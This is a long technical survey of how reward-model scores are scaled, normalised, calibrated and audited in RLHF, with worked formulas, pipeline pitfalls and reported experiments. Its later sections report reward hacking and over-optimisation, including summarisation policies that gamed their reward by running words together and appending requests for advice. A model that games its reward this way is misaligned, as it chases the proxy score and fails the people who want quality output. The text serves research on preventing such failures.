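A developer can compute the mean and standard deviation once or keep updating them during training. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes the second approach, which subtracts the current training batch's mean and divides by its standard deviation to steady the gradients.

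Normalising scores by each batch's mean and standard deviation can give the same response different rewards at different times. If an early batch has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, a response that scores 2 gets a reward of 1. If a later batch has mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5, the same response gets −2. The change of zero does little harm unless the code also uses a fixed penalty or threshold. The change of unit matters more, because halving the standard deviation has the same effect as halving β, which weakens the KL penalty just when the policy has moved away from the text the reward model learned from. The average normalised reward also stays at zero, so the developer has to log raw scores to see whether they are rising. Group normalisation recomputes both statistics for each prompt.

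*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses frozen statistics in robotics. Its reward model, trained only on successful demonstrations, predicts how the scene should change in a successful attempt and scores the robot's actual movement by how well it matches that prediction in direction and size. Before training a policy, the team estimates the mean and standard deviation of each task's scores from previously collected attempts, then freezes them so that the mapping from raw score to reward never changes.

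The zero can matter more for a robot than for a chatbot, because the robot receives a reward at every step. If the average reward per step is positive and the episode ends when the task succeeds, the robot may collect more reward by delaying success.

In simulation, Zhang and colleagues trained policies to close a drawer and a microwave, using either their own reward model or an earlier one, Robo-Dopamine, with frozen statistics in both cases. Policies trained with their model reached nearly full success on both tasks, while those trained with Robo-Dopamine solved neither. Among the 20% of microwave checkpoints with the highest model reward, the true success rate was 100% with their model and 0.5% with Robo-Dopamine. A consistent scale evidently doesn't make up for a score that rewards the wrong movements. Since the statistics were frozen in both cases, the experiment doesn't show whether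 freezing works better than updating.

Open training libraries differ in which of these steps they apply, and their defaults can change between releases. A developer can test the installed version by adding 50 to every raw score, rerunning one training step with the same random seed, and comparing the policy updates. If the updates differ by more than rounding error, the code depends on the zero.

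### Centring the scores while training the reward model

Instead of correcting the scores afterwards, a developer can add a penalty to the reward model's loss that keeps them near zero. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, use such a penalty on unusually noisy data. They cut web pages about mathematics into passages, split each passage in two, and treat the true continuation as the chosen response and the continuations of other passages as rejected ones. Their loss is

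$$L=L_{\text{BT}}+c\;\mathbb{E}\big[s_{\text{chosen}}^2+\overline{s_{\text{rejected}}^2}\big],$$

where $L_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss, $s$ is a score, the bar averages over the rejected continuations, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. It is meant to stop the level of the scores from drifting and to stop weak labels from inflating the gaps.

The penalty acts on both problems, as a little algebra shows. For one chosen and one rejected response with midpoint $m$ and gap $\Delta$,

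$$s_{\text{chosen}}^2+s_{\text{rejected}}^2=2m^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^2 .$$

The term in $m$ pulls each prompt's midpoint towards zero, which a global constant can't do. The term in $\Delta$ shrinks the gap. When every label for a pair favours the same response, the penalty makes the loss lowest at a finite gap, about 3.4 points for $c=0.01$ and 1.6 points for $c=0.1$. That gap depends on $c$, which the developer chooses, so the penalty stabilises the unit without making it match people's preferences. Penalising the square of the two scores' sum would pull the midpoint towards zero without shrinking the gap.

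The zero from such a penalty is relative to the training data. The scores for a prompt's two responses end up centred on zero whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible. On new prompts, the midpoint is not guaranteed to stay at zero.

Fan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model with and without the penalty. The best average gain on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, was 7.7 points with the penalty and 6.4 without it, although the best gains on individual parts of the benchmark were slightly higher without it. They also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 32 answers to school mathematics problems. With the penalty, the highest accuracy was more than 5 points above that of an untrained reward model, compared with 2.8 points without it. Accuracy without the penalty peaked when the model chose among a few answers, and eventually fell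 below that of a random pick as the number of answers grew.

They suspect that the penalty reduces spuriously high scores. Picking the best answer to one prompt depends only on the order of the scores, so the gain can't come from a better zero. The penalty must have changed which answers scored highest. The gain is useful, but it doesn't show whether centring makes scores more comparable across prompts.

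### Reference responses as a test

Responses of known quality can also show whether the scores are sensible. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with minimal edits, then checked whether the reward model preferred the edited versions. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people (84.1%). They also damaged reference summaries by swapping the roles of the people in them, and the same model preferred the originals 97.2% of the time.

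The edits also exposed a bias that was not visible in the overall figure of 82.8%. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on 400 attempts by real robots, of which 234 had succeeded. A successful attempt outscored a failed one 95% of the time under their reward model and 41% of the time under Robo-Dopamine, which therefore tended to score failures higher. When they scored successful attempts against the wrong instruction, their model's scores fell, as they should. Robo-Dopamine later failed in the simulated training too, which is encouraging for this kind of check, but the comparison involves very few reward models, one of which the team had built.

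These tests suggest a broader procedure, which extends published practice but is not an established protocol. For each kind of prompt, the developer scores human references, samples from the supervised and base models, and deliberately damaged references. The table uses invented numbers for a reward model that works on chat but not on code. Each damaged program contains one planted error.

| Source of response | Chat: average score | Chat: outscores the reference | Code: average score | Code: outscores the reference |
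|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 1.2 | – | 6.1 | – |
| Supervised model | 0.8 | 39% | 6.0 | 41% |
| Base model | −1.5 | 3% | 5.7 | 17% |
| Damaged reference | −2.6 | under 1% | 5.9 | 32% |

The references' averages differ by 4.9 points between chat and code, so no single constant can centre both. The four sources also span 3.8 points on chat and only 0.4 on code, which suggests that a one-point gap reflects a different gap in quality in each domain, though the code samples might really be closer in quality. The last row is the clearest sign of a problem, because a program with a planted error should almost never outscore the correct version.

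The expected order needs some human evidence, except in obvious cases such as a good answer outscoring gibberish. In the Reddit data, labelers preferred one supervised model's summaries to the reference summaries 43% of the time, so a reward model that scores the references far above that model's samples exaggerates the gap. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt 71% of the time. A developer can compare figures like these with the win rates that the reward model's scores imply.

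Passing this test is weak evidence that the reward model will correctly score text the policy writes later in training, and the planted errors cover only the faults the developer thought of.

### Replacing scores by ranks

Quantile calibration replaces a response's score with the share of reference-policy responses that score lower, which gives each prompt its own zero and unit. Balashankar and colleagues estimate this share as follows.

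1. Before training, draw $K=100$ responses from the reference policy for each training prompt, score them and sort the scores.
2. During training, score each new response and find the share of the 100 that it outscores.
3. Optionally transform this number, then use it as the reward in PPO with the usual KL penalty.

Quantile calibration provably gives the same result under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, so adding an offset, doubling every score or stretching some of the gaps between scores has no effect. In an earlier example, three equally likely responses had true values of 0, 1 and 2, and a faulty reward model scored them 0, 1 and 8. Quantile calibration gives 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83 for both sets of numbers.

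If ties are negligible, the calibrated scores of the reference policy's own responses are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. A given β therefore has the same effect for any prompt and any reward model. By their formulas, the best policy with β at 0.1 beats the reference policy 90% of the time, as scored by the reward model, at a KL divergence of 1.3 nats from it. With β at 0.01, it wins 99% of the time at 3.6 nats.

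Uniformity also limits how far training can amplify a rare response. A response with calibrated score $u$ becomes more likely by the factor

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)},$$

which is largest at $u=1$, where it is about $1/\beta$. With β at 0.05, no response can become more than about 20 times as likely, however much the reward model overrates it. For raw scores that span one point, the corresponding limit was 485 million.

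With only 100 samples, the calibrated score is an estimate. Balashankar and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error for every possible response to a prompt is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2K}}.$$

For $K=100$ and 95% confidence, this bound is $\sqrt{3.69/200}$, or about 0.14. Halving the bound takes 400 samples per prompt. Typical errors are smaller: the standard error is 0.05 for a response in the middle of the range and 0.02 near the 95th percentile. But with β at 0.05, an error of 0.14 in the gap between two responses changes their odds by a factor of about 15.

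The team tested whether ordinary scores were already uniform by scoring 100 reference responses to each of ten random prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and plotting the scores against their ranks. The scores for most prompts deviated clearly, and by different amounts, from the straight line that a uniform spread would give. The team calls this miscalibration, but it isn't evidence that the preference probabilities are wrong, because an accurate reward model should give nearly equal scores to responses that are about equally good. The plot does show that one gain and one bias could not put all ten prompts on the same scale.

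The training experiments used Google's PaLM 2 models on helpfulness, harmlessness and Reddit summarisation, with β between 0.01 and 0.09. A larger reward model, which agreed with human labels on about 77% of pairs, judged the results. Quantile calibration without any further transformation achieved better win rates for a given KL divergence than the alternatives, including PPO on the raw scores, on helpfulness and harmlessness. It matched them on summarisation.

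The paper's larger gains, of up to 8% on summarisation, come from a different setting, in which the finished model writes several answers and a reward model picks one. They also rely on an extra transformation suited to that setting, so they don't show the effect of calibration alone.

The method also matched GRPO on ordinary win rates. The comparison used a restricted form of GRPO, which drew its groups of 100 samples from a fixed policy and trained for only two epochs, so it is weak evidence about a full GRPO run. Quantile calibration does its sampling once, before training. The team puts this step at about 29% of total training time, which is consistent with 100 forward passes per prompt compared with 80 epochs of forward and backward passes.

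Balashankar and colleagues also report that calibration reduces reward hacking. They added a phrase, such as "Sure" for helpfulness, to the preferred responses in the training data, then tested on pairs where the worse response had the phrase. Calibrated reward models were more accurate than uncalibrated ones. Ranking alone can't explain this, because it never reverses the order of two responses to one prompt. The difference presumably arose in training, since the team trained the calibrated reward models separately.

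### What a rank discards

Ranking discards how far apart the scores are, which can make training worse. In Gans's example, an overrated response scores 0.64 and a good one 0.62. The reference policy produces the overrated response only 2% of the time, so that response gets a calibrated score of 0.99, while the good one gets 0.74. Ranking therefore widens the gap from 0.02 to 0.25. With the best choice of β, training on the calibrated scores raises the share of acceptable responses to 0.82, compared with 0.86 for the raw scores.

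Ranks also saturate. A response that outscores all 100 samples gets a reward of 1, however far above them it scores. If every response from the policy does this, the rewards no longer distinguish between them and only the KL penalty still affects training. This happens sooner when β is small. At a β of 0.1, about 10% of the best policy's output comes from the top 1% of the reference policy's responses, as ranked by reward. At 0.01, the share is 63%, and ranking against 100 samples hardly distinguishes between such responses. The number of samples should therefore be several times $1/\beta$. The team's 100 samples fell short of this at the lower end of their range of β.

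A defender of saturation can reply that the score gaps it removes were often unreliable. Earlier examples showed that training time, label noise and the type of text can all distort these gaps, and a policy can exploit an exaggerated one. Saturation also limits the reward for an extreme score, which stops a policy from pursuing rare scoring errors as well as real excellence.

Some evidence suggests that the loss is small in practice. On the helpfulness task, Balashankar and colleagues also compared the judge's average raw scores, and quantile calibration beat the alternatives on that measure too. A policy that won often but only by tiny margins should not have done so well. However, this evidence comes from one task, and the unit of the judge's scores is unverified.

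Transforming the ranks can restore some of the incentive to improve responses that already rank near the top. With a reward of $e^{10u}$, which the team used for picking the best of several answers, moving $u$ from 0.9 to 1.0 raises the reward 148 times as much as moving it from 0.4 to 0.5. However, responses tied at 1 stay tied. Sampling new reference responses from the improved policy would separate them, but the zero would then move during training.

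If a held-out check supports the score gaps, a developer can keep them by subtracting the median of the same 100 reference scores from each response's score. This removes the prompt's offset without extra sampling and sets the score of the reference policy's typical response to zero. However, it no longer limits extreme scores, so a single overrated response can again dominate training.

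## Changing the input format and watching the score

A good reference response can score badly because of a fault in the reward model or in the code that prepares its input. Preference datasets contain finished text, while a policy in training produces batches of token IDs, with padding added to the shorter sequences. Developers often write separate code for the two cases, so a reward model that ranks held-out pairs well may receive differently formatted input once reinforcement learning begins. Running the same responses through both versions and comparing the scores can reveal this without new human judgments.

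### From the policy's tokens to the score

A token number is an index into one model's vocabulary. One form of the word "love" is number 2182 in Google's Gemma 2 and number 3021 in Meta's Llama 3.2, two of the vocabularies searched in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). If the policy and the reward model come from different families, the code has to decode the policy's token numbers into text and tokenise that text again for the reward model. Otherwise, the reward model receives unrelated words and its scores are meaningless.

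Decoding can lose small details, such as a leading space. Many tokenisers treat a word with a space in front of it as a different token from the same word without one. Huang and colleagues therefore end every prompt with "TL;DR:" and no space, then put exactly one space before the summary. A mistake here may change the score only slightly. One of Christian and colleagues' reward models gives the two forms of "love" 4.34 and 4.31 points. Decoding may also strip the end token, which the developer then has to put back.

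The code then wraps the prompt and response in a template. For the Reddit task, the template is plain text with labelled lines for the forum, title and post. Chat models use special markers to show who is speaking. A reward model trained with one layout may score the same words differently in another, because the layout is part of its input.

Long inputs must be truncated at the same place for the policy and the reward model. Huang and colleagues limit the prompt to 512 tokens and remove whole paragraphs from the end of a post that exceeds this. One of their examples shrinks from 519 tokens to 449 and loses the end of the story. If the policy had received the full post and the reward model only the shortened one, an accurate summary of the ending would look made up.

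Cutting from the end of the combined text is worse, because it can remove the end token. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, an article by the benchmark's maintainers, shows five tokenised inputs for one public reward model. Truncation had removed the end token from two of them, although the tokeniser was set to add one. Both also begin with two start tokens, probably because the template and the tokeniser each added one.

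Inputs in a batch must have equal length, so the code pads the short ones with filler and tells the model to ignore it. Reward model training usually puts the filler on the right, after the response. During generation, it must go on the left, before the prompt, so that new tokens directly follow real ones. The policy may also keep sampling after its end token until it reaches a fixed length. The code then has to replace everything after the end token with filler, or the reward model will score the extra text as part of the response.

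Every token also has a position number, which should not count filler. In an example from Huang and colleagues' earlier reproduction of OpenAI's code, the prompt is one token followed by two filler tokens, and the response is three tokens long. The response should get positions 1, 2 and 3, but code that counts every token in the row gives it 3, 4 and 5. The amount of filler often depends on the longest prompt in the batch, so with uncorrected positions the same response could score differently depending on which other prompts are in the batch. With correct positions, GPT-2's outputs agreed to four decimal places whether the filler came before the prompt or after it. The library already adjusts positions during generation, so when the team also supplied its own, the positions were corrected twice and generation collapsed.

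Finally, the code picks the token at which to read the score. The model computes a value at every token, but the training loss uses only the one at the end token. Training therefore doesn't push the other values towards any particular number, and a developer can't correct them by rescaling.

It is easy to read the wrong token. Huang and colleagues' reward model code finds the first filler token and steps back one place, which works if filler has its own token and comes only after the response. Many developers use the end token as filler, so the search stops at the response's own end token and the code reads the summary's last word or full stop instead. If there is filler on the left, a search of the whole row stops at position 0 and steps back to −1, which Python interprets as the last position. For a short response, that position holds filler.

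Reward models also differ in which token the score is read from. OpenAI's 2019 code reads it from the last token of a fixed-length text. In 2023, Huang and colleagues described OpenAI's later summarisation code as reading it from the token before the end token, but in 2024 they described it as reading from the end token itself. Anyone who adopts a public reward model has to find out which token its developers trained the score on. A response cut off at the length limit has no end token, so it receives the fixed penalty of −1.

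### Small errors and large ones

Switching between left and right padding may barely change the average score. For Huang and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, it changed the average by about 0.0005 points, compared with a spread of 1.91 points between responses. But training depends on individual scores, and these could have changed by more if increases and decreases cancelled in the average.

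RewardBench's maintainers investigated a larger discrepancy after a user found that a reward model's agreement with the same labels changed with the batch size. Agreement was 42.9% when the program scored one input at a time, 47.6% with two and 48.0% with three. While looking for the cause, the maintainers gave five identical copies of one text to a reward model built on DeBERTa, an older language model. It scored them −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the largest gap between these scores implies that people would prefer one copy to another 68% of the time. Group normalisation would give the first copy a reward of 1.94 and the other four negative rewards, so the policy would learn from differences that don't exist. A correctly batched model gave the same text −1.11 all five times.

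Even correct code leaves some numerical noise. With a strong reward model, agreement rose from 76.4% to 77.6% as the batch size went from 1 to 20, a net change of 11 pairs out of 985. Interconnects estimates the unavoidable error at 1–3% for most results of this kind. Average scores are a poor guide to this noise. In one run of the user's original model, with the wrong template and the original padding settings, raising the batch size from 1 to 5 changed the net result by 45 pairs, yet the average scores of the chosen and rejected responses each moved by less than 0.001 points. Many of the pairs must have been close to ties.

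This noise matters more when the responses are similar. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) rescored identical inputs at a different batch size. This reversed 0.2–4.3% of choices between different sentences, but 2–20% of those between sentences that differed only in a pronoun.

The output layer can also cause errors. The usual class for reward models in the Hugging Face library returns one number per category, so an ordinary reward model should have one category. Interconnects found that many public models have more. This is intentional in some, such as ArmoRM, which predicts 19 qualities and combines them, but in others the user can't be sure which number is the score. An older OpenAssistant model with the wrong number of outputs agreed with the labels on 59–60% of pairs, compared with 76–78% for the strong model. The two models also differ in other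 ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the outputs alone. If a program failed to load the trained output layer and created a new one, the new layer's weights would be random. The mean and spread of the scores might still look normal, but agreement with the labels on held-out pairs should fall to near chance.

A wrong chat template can shift scores without changing the ranking much. The model in the user's report predicts cost, so it should score worse responses higher, and agreement below 50% isn't by itself a fault. With the correct template, chosen responses averaged 3.61 and rejected ones 3.77. With the wrong template, the averages fell to 2.68 and 2.77, and the gap between them shrank by almost half. Agreement at a batch size of 1 barely changed, from 45.2% to 46.6%, so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the drop of about a point. The padding and truncation settings may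 also have differed, so the template may not be the only cause.

*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects when scoring robot videos with general video-language models. The method shows the model a video up to some moment, adds a statement that the robot completes a given task, and asks whether the statement is true. The score is the log probability the model gives to the word "True". This score should rise during a successful attempt, so the paper measures the rank correlation between score and time, where 1 means that the score always rises.

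| Robot | Qwen3-VL-8B, plain prompt | Qwen3-VL-8B, chat template | Molmo2-8B, plain prompt | Molmo2-8B, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed YAM | 0.947 | 0.269 | 0.570 | 0.408 |
| Franka | 0.943 | 0.528 | 0.696 | 0.615 |
| Single-arm YAM | 0.946 | 0.703 | 0.691 | 0.546 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.500 | 0.652 | 0.523 |

Rank correlation ignores shifts and changes of unit, so the template must have changed the order of the scores. The size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary reward models, because this score comes from a word's probability rather than from an output layer trained to produce it. A chat template probably makes the model begin a reply instead of completing a sentence, which changes which next words are likely. The ablation's effect also varies greatly between robots and between models, so testing one robot would not have reliably predicted the results for the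 others.

### Rewording the prompt or the response

Unlike checks of the input pipeline, rewording a text tests whether its score depends on its meaning or its phrasing. It can also show that a benchmark measures the wrong thing.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested five reward models on an ethics test made of pairs of situations, one more pleasant than the other. Their prompt asked whether the following situation was pleasant, and they scored each situation as if it were the response. The models scored the more pleasant situation higher 41.7–58.5% of the time. The researchers then changed the prompt to ask for a description of a pleasant situation, so that each text was a sensible response, and the same models' accuracy rose to 69.3–78.7%. On a test of moral acceptability, a similar change raised one 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 39.4% to 99.6%. A developer who had seen only the first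 results might have discarded a sound reward model.

They also had the models choose between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, with and without an explicit instruction to continue the text. Adding the instruction reversed 13–23% of choices, well above the noise from batch size. InternLM2-7B changed most when the alternative was an irrelevant sentence. It preferred the irrelevant sentence to the stereotyped one in 56% of pairs without the instruction, but in only 13% with it.

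Christian and colleagues gave ten reward models a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a response, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. When they replaced "greatest" with "best", the new scores correlated highly with the original ones in all ten models, as they should for prompts that mean nearly the same thing.

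Asking for the worst thing ever did not simply reverse the ranking of tokens. Much of this is reasonable, since a fragment of computer code is a bad answer to either question. Some tokens, such as "depends", scored well on both. After allowing for how positive or negative a word was, common words scored significantly higher in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". So two prompts that mean nearly the same can produce similar scores overall and still differ in how strongly an irrelevant trait affects them. The search covers only one-token responses, which a policy rarely writes, so it provides little evidence about how rewording affects full answers.

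Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, tested longer responses and used a statistical test to separate systematic effects from chance. They take pairs with a known better response and compute the confidence that the reward model gives to it, which is the logistic function of the score difference. They then alter the pairs and compute the confidence again. For pair $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the drop in confidence. The effect size is

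$$\hat e=\frac{\text{mean of }\Delta_i}{\text{standard deviation of }\Delta_i}.$$

A sign-flip test checks whether chance could explain the average drop. It flips the sign of each $\Delta_i$ at random and recomputes the test statistic, which is $\hat e$ times the square root of the number of pairs. If the alteration has no systematic effect, a drop should be as likely as a rise of the same size, so the flipped data are as plausible as the real data. If 4 of 999 randomly flipped datasets give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(4+1)/(999+1)=0.005$. Comparing each pair with its own altered version removes the variation between easy and hard pairs, which would otherwise hide small effects.

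Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models on the chat questions of RM-Bench, using ten alterations. That makes 260 tests, and about 13 would look significant at a 5% threshold even if no alteration had any effect. A correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported drops. It sets separate thresholds for prompt and response alterations, since real effects may be more common in one group.

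In the published results, 22 of the 26 models had a significant drop under at least one alteration, although the paper's text gives 21. Translating the responses caused a significant drop in all 22, with effect sizes from 0.14 to 0.74, and replacing words with synonyms caused one in 20. Adding a meaningless username to the prompt affected 12 models, and adding quotation marks for emphasis affected only 2. Models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

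These results don't all show errors. A synonym can spoil a precise answer, and people may have weaker preferences between two translated responses to an English question. The username is a clearer test, because it shouldn't affect anyone's preference.

An effect size also doesn't give the size of the drop. An average drop of 1 percentage point with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same effect size, 0.5, as an average drop of 10 points with a standard deviation of 20. The test also detects only drops, not gaps that grow. Adding headings and lists raised the confidence of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with an effect size of −0.49. This isn't a failure by the audit's standard, but larger gaps make a policy move further at the same β.

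For each of ten of the reward models, the team also trained one policy on ordinary data and another on data altered in the same ways. GPT-5 then compared the two. The higher a reward model's risk in the audit, the worse its altered-data policy did, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The team had chosen five low-risk and five high-risk models, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would among typical models.

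### Scoring the same responses through both paths

The audit uses score differences, so it can't detect a shift that affects both responses equally. A developer can find such shifts by comparing each response's scores from the two paths. The procedure below combines the checks that these cases suggest.

1. Sample several responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the reference policy, and keep the token numbers exactly as the policy produced them. Add very short responses, very long prompts and responses that reached the length limit.
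2. Score each response with the code that prepared the preference data, and again with the code that reinforcement learning will use. For each score, save the final list of tokens and the position at which the code read the value.
3. Compare the token lists, leaving out filler, and check that both readings fall on the end token. If they match, the remaining suspects are padding, positions, numerical precision and the loaded weights.
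4. Run the preference-data code a second time with another batch size, to measure how much the scores vary by themselves.

The unusual cases matter because faults often affect only a few inputs. If truncation removes the end token from 1% of responses, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

Write $a_{ij}$ for the score of response $j$ to prompt $i$ through the preference-data code, and $b_{ij}$ for its score through the reinforcement learning code. The relation between them can take the form

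$$b_{ij}=s_i+k\,a_{ij}+e_{ij},$$

where $s_i$ is a shift for the prompt, $k$ is a change of unit and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains. If both paths work, $s_i$ is 0, $k$ is 1 and $e_{ij}$ is no larger than the noise from step 4. The table shows three invented faults in their pure form, for four responses to one prompt.

| Fault | Scores of responses A, B, C and D | Mean shift | Spread relative to the original | Pairs reversed |
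|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2, 0.7, 0.2, −0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 of 6 |
| Uniform shift | 0.2, −0.3, −0.8, −1.1 | −1 | 1 | 0 of 6 |
| Change of unit | 0.6, 0.35, 0.1, −0.05 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0 of 6 |
| Reordering | 0.7, −0.1, 1.2, 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 6 |

Reordering is the most harmful of these faults, and the mean and spread don't reveal it. Training would now favour response C, which should have come third. No formula applied to the new scores can restore the order for every prompt, because the scores don't contain the necessary information. The developer has to find and correct the step where the inputs diverge.

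A uniform shift is harmless if the training code uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Otherwise the developer can subtract the shift from the scores, or move every fixed penalty and threshold by the same amount. Halving the unit has the same effect as doubling β, and multiplying the scores by 2 corrects it if $k$ is the same for code, chat and other kinds of prompt. Group normalisation hides both faults. It's still worth finding the cause, because a wrong template that only shifts the scores of short chats may change how long chats are ranked.

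A tolerance in raw points won't carry over from one reward model to another. Across Christian and colleagues' ten models, the average score for the same question ranged from about −30 to 17, and the standard deviation from under 0.04 to 3.5. A shift of 0.05 points is trivial for some of these models but larger than the standard deviation for others, so developers should divide shifts by the typical spread of scores within a prompt. They should also check how far apart the scores in each reversed pair were originally. Reversals among near-ties are often noise, while a reversed gap of two points almost always means the inputs differ.

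### What a stable score can hide

If both paths contain the same mistake, they will still agree. For example, a developer who writes both paths for someone else's reward model might use the wrong template in each. To catch such a mistake, the developer can run the new code on a few examples whose scores the model's creators have published, or use it to reproduce a benchmark result.

Scores that stay stable under rewording can also be wrong. A reward model that overrates confident wording will overrate it in any layout, and a model that gave every response a score of 3 would pass every invariance test. Invariance tests therefore need to be paired with tests in which the meaning changes and the score should change too.

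Chen and colleagues recognised that their own measure, rank correlation, would be perfect for any score that simply rose with time, whatever the robot was doing, so they paired videos of successful attempts with instructions for other tasks. The average score fell from −1.68 with the right instruction to −5.04 with a wrong one. They also scored each of 20 final videos against all 20 instructions and normalised the results, so that a score which ignored the instruction would put 5% of its weight on the correct matches. Their method with Qwen3-VL-8B put 42% there. Robometer-4B, a trained reward model that tracked progress well on the same benchmark, put 15%.

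## Training runs checked by an independent judge

None of the checks described so far requires training a policy. To learn how a faulty score affects a policy, an experimenter has to optimise the policy against that score and measure the result by another standard. Usually, the experimenter trains a policy on the reward model's score, the proxy, and stops at intervals to sample responses to prompts kept out of training. Both the reward model and a separate judge score these responses. The judge may be a panel of people, a larger reward model or a language model. The experimenter then plots both sets of scores against the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

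If the proxy reward and the judge's scores both rise, training is working. If the proxy reward rises while the judge's scores fall, the policy is over-optimising. If both fall, the training algorithm has broken down, which requires different remedies. The judge's scores have to be kept out of training, including the choice of settings, because an experimenter who adjusts the settings until those scores look good is partly optimising for them.

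Doubling every proxy score or adding 50 to each one changes the proxy curve in such a plot, but the judge's curve still peaks at the same divergence if the training run is the same. The vertical gap between the curves therefore means little unless both are on a common scale.

### A synthetic gold standard

The best-known form of this design comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score. Because the gold model made the labels, its scores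 are correct by definition. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies to reflect the fact that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

The gold model always marked the response it scored higher as preferred, even when the two scores were nearly equal. These noiseless labels don't show how large the gaps between scores are, so the proxies' units were unreliable. After the runs, Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, divided the gold scores by their standard deviation, and rescaled each proxy to fit the gold model's preference probabilities. They argue that rescaling after the runs instead of before probably made no difference, because their optimiser, Adam, adapts its steps to the size of the gradient. That argument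 applies to most of their runs, which had no KL penalty, but in runs with one, the proxy's unit would have determined the penalty's strength relative to the reward.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that the gold score first rose and then fell under both PPO and best-of-N sampling. The table gives the formula for the gold score under each method and the position of the peak calculated from it, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each reward model.

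| Method | Gold score | $d$ at the peak | Gold score at the peak | $d$ where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | $d(a-b\,d)$ | $a/(2b)$ | $a^2/(4b)$ | $a/b$ |
| Reinforcement learning | $d(a-b\log d)$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

With invented values of 0.6 for $a$ and 0.2 for $b$, the reinforcement learning formula gives a gold score that peaks at 1.48 when the policy is 55 nats from its starting point. The score drops to 0.99 at 200 nats, and by 403 nats the policy is no better than before training. Whatever the constants, the formula predicts that the gain will be gone at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-N. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

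The team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, a divergence of about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted the gold score for up to 60,000 samples, or 10 nats. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which a developer can see without a judge.

Larger reward models and more labels both improved the gold score. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Using four times as many labels improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same labels did not improve it. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

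Some of the shortfall is noise. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, and the error has a quarter of the variance of true quality. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises true quality by 80% of the gain in the proxy score. That share is never negative, so this kind of noise can't explain a falling gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to text unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

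The most disputed result in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concerns the KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy score but no higher gold score, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. PPO also uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so divergence can't be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

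### Two failed runs on Reddit summaries

In their reproduction of Reddit summarisation, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to compare the trained models' summaries with the human-written references. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries nearly 80% of the time. Two of the four runs with 1-billion-parameter models failed. They ended about 50 and 85 nats from the reference policy, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time.

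These runs did well on the training objective. With β at 0.05, the penalty took about 2.5 and 4.25 points off their rewards, but their totals were still higher than those of the other runs. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the policies had moved by at least roughly 1 and 1.6 nats per token, compared with about 0.2 in the robust-optimisation experiments described earlier. The source of the reward is visible in the text. One policy had learned to run its words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia", and to end with a request for opinions and advice.

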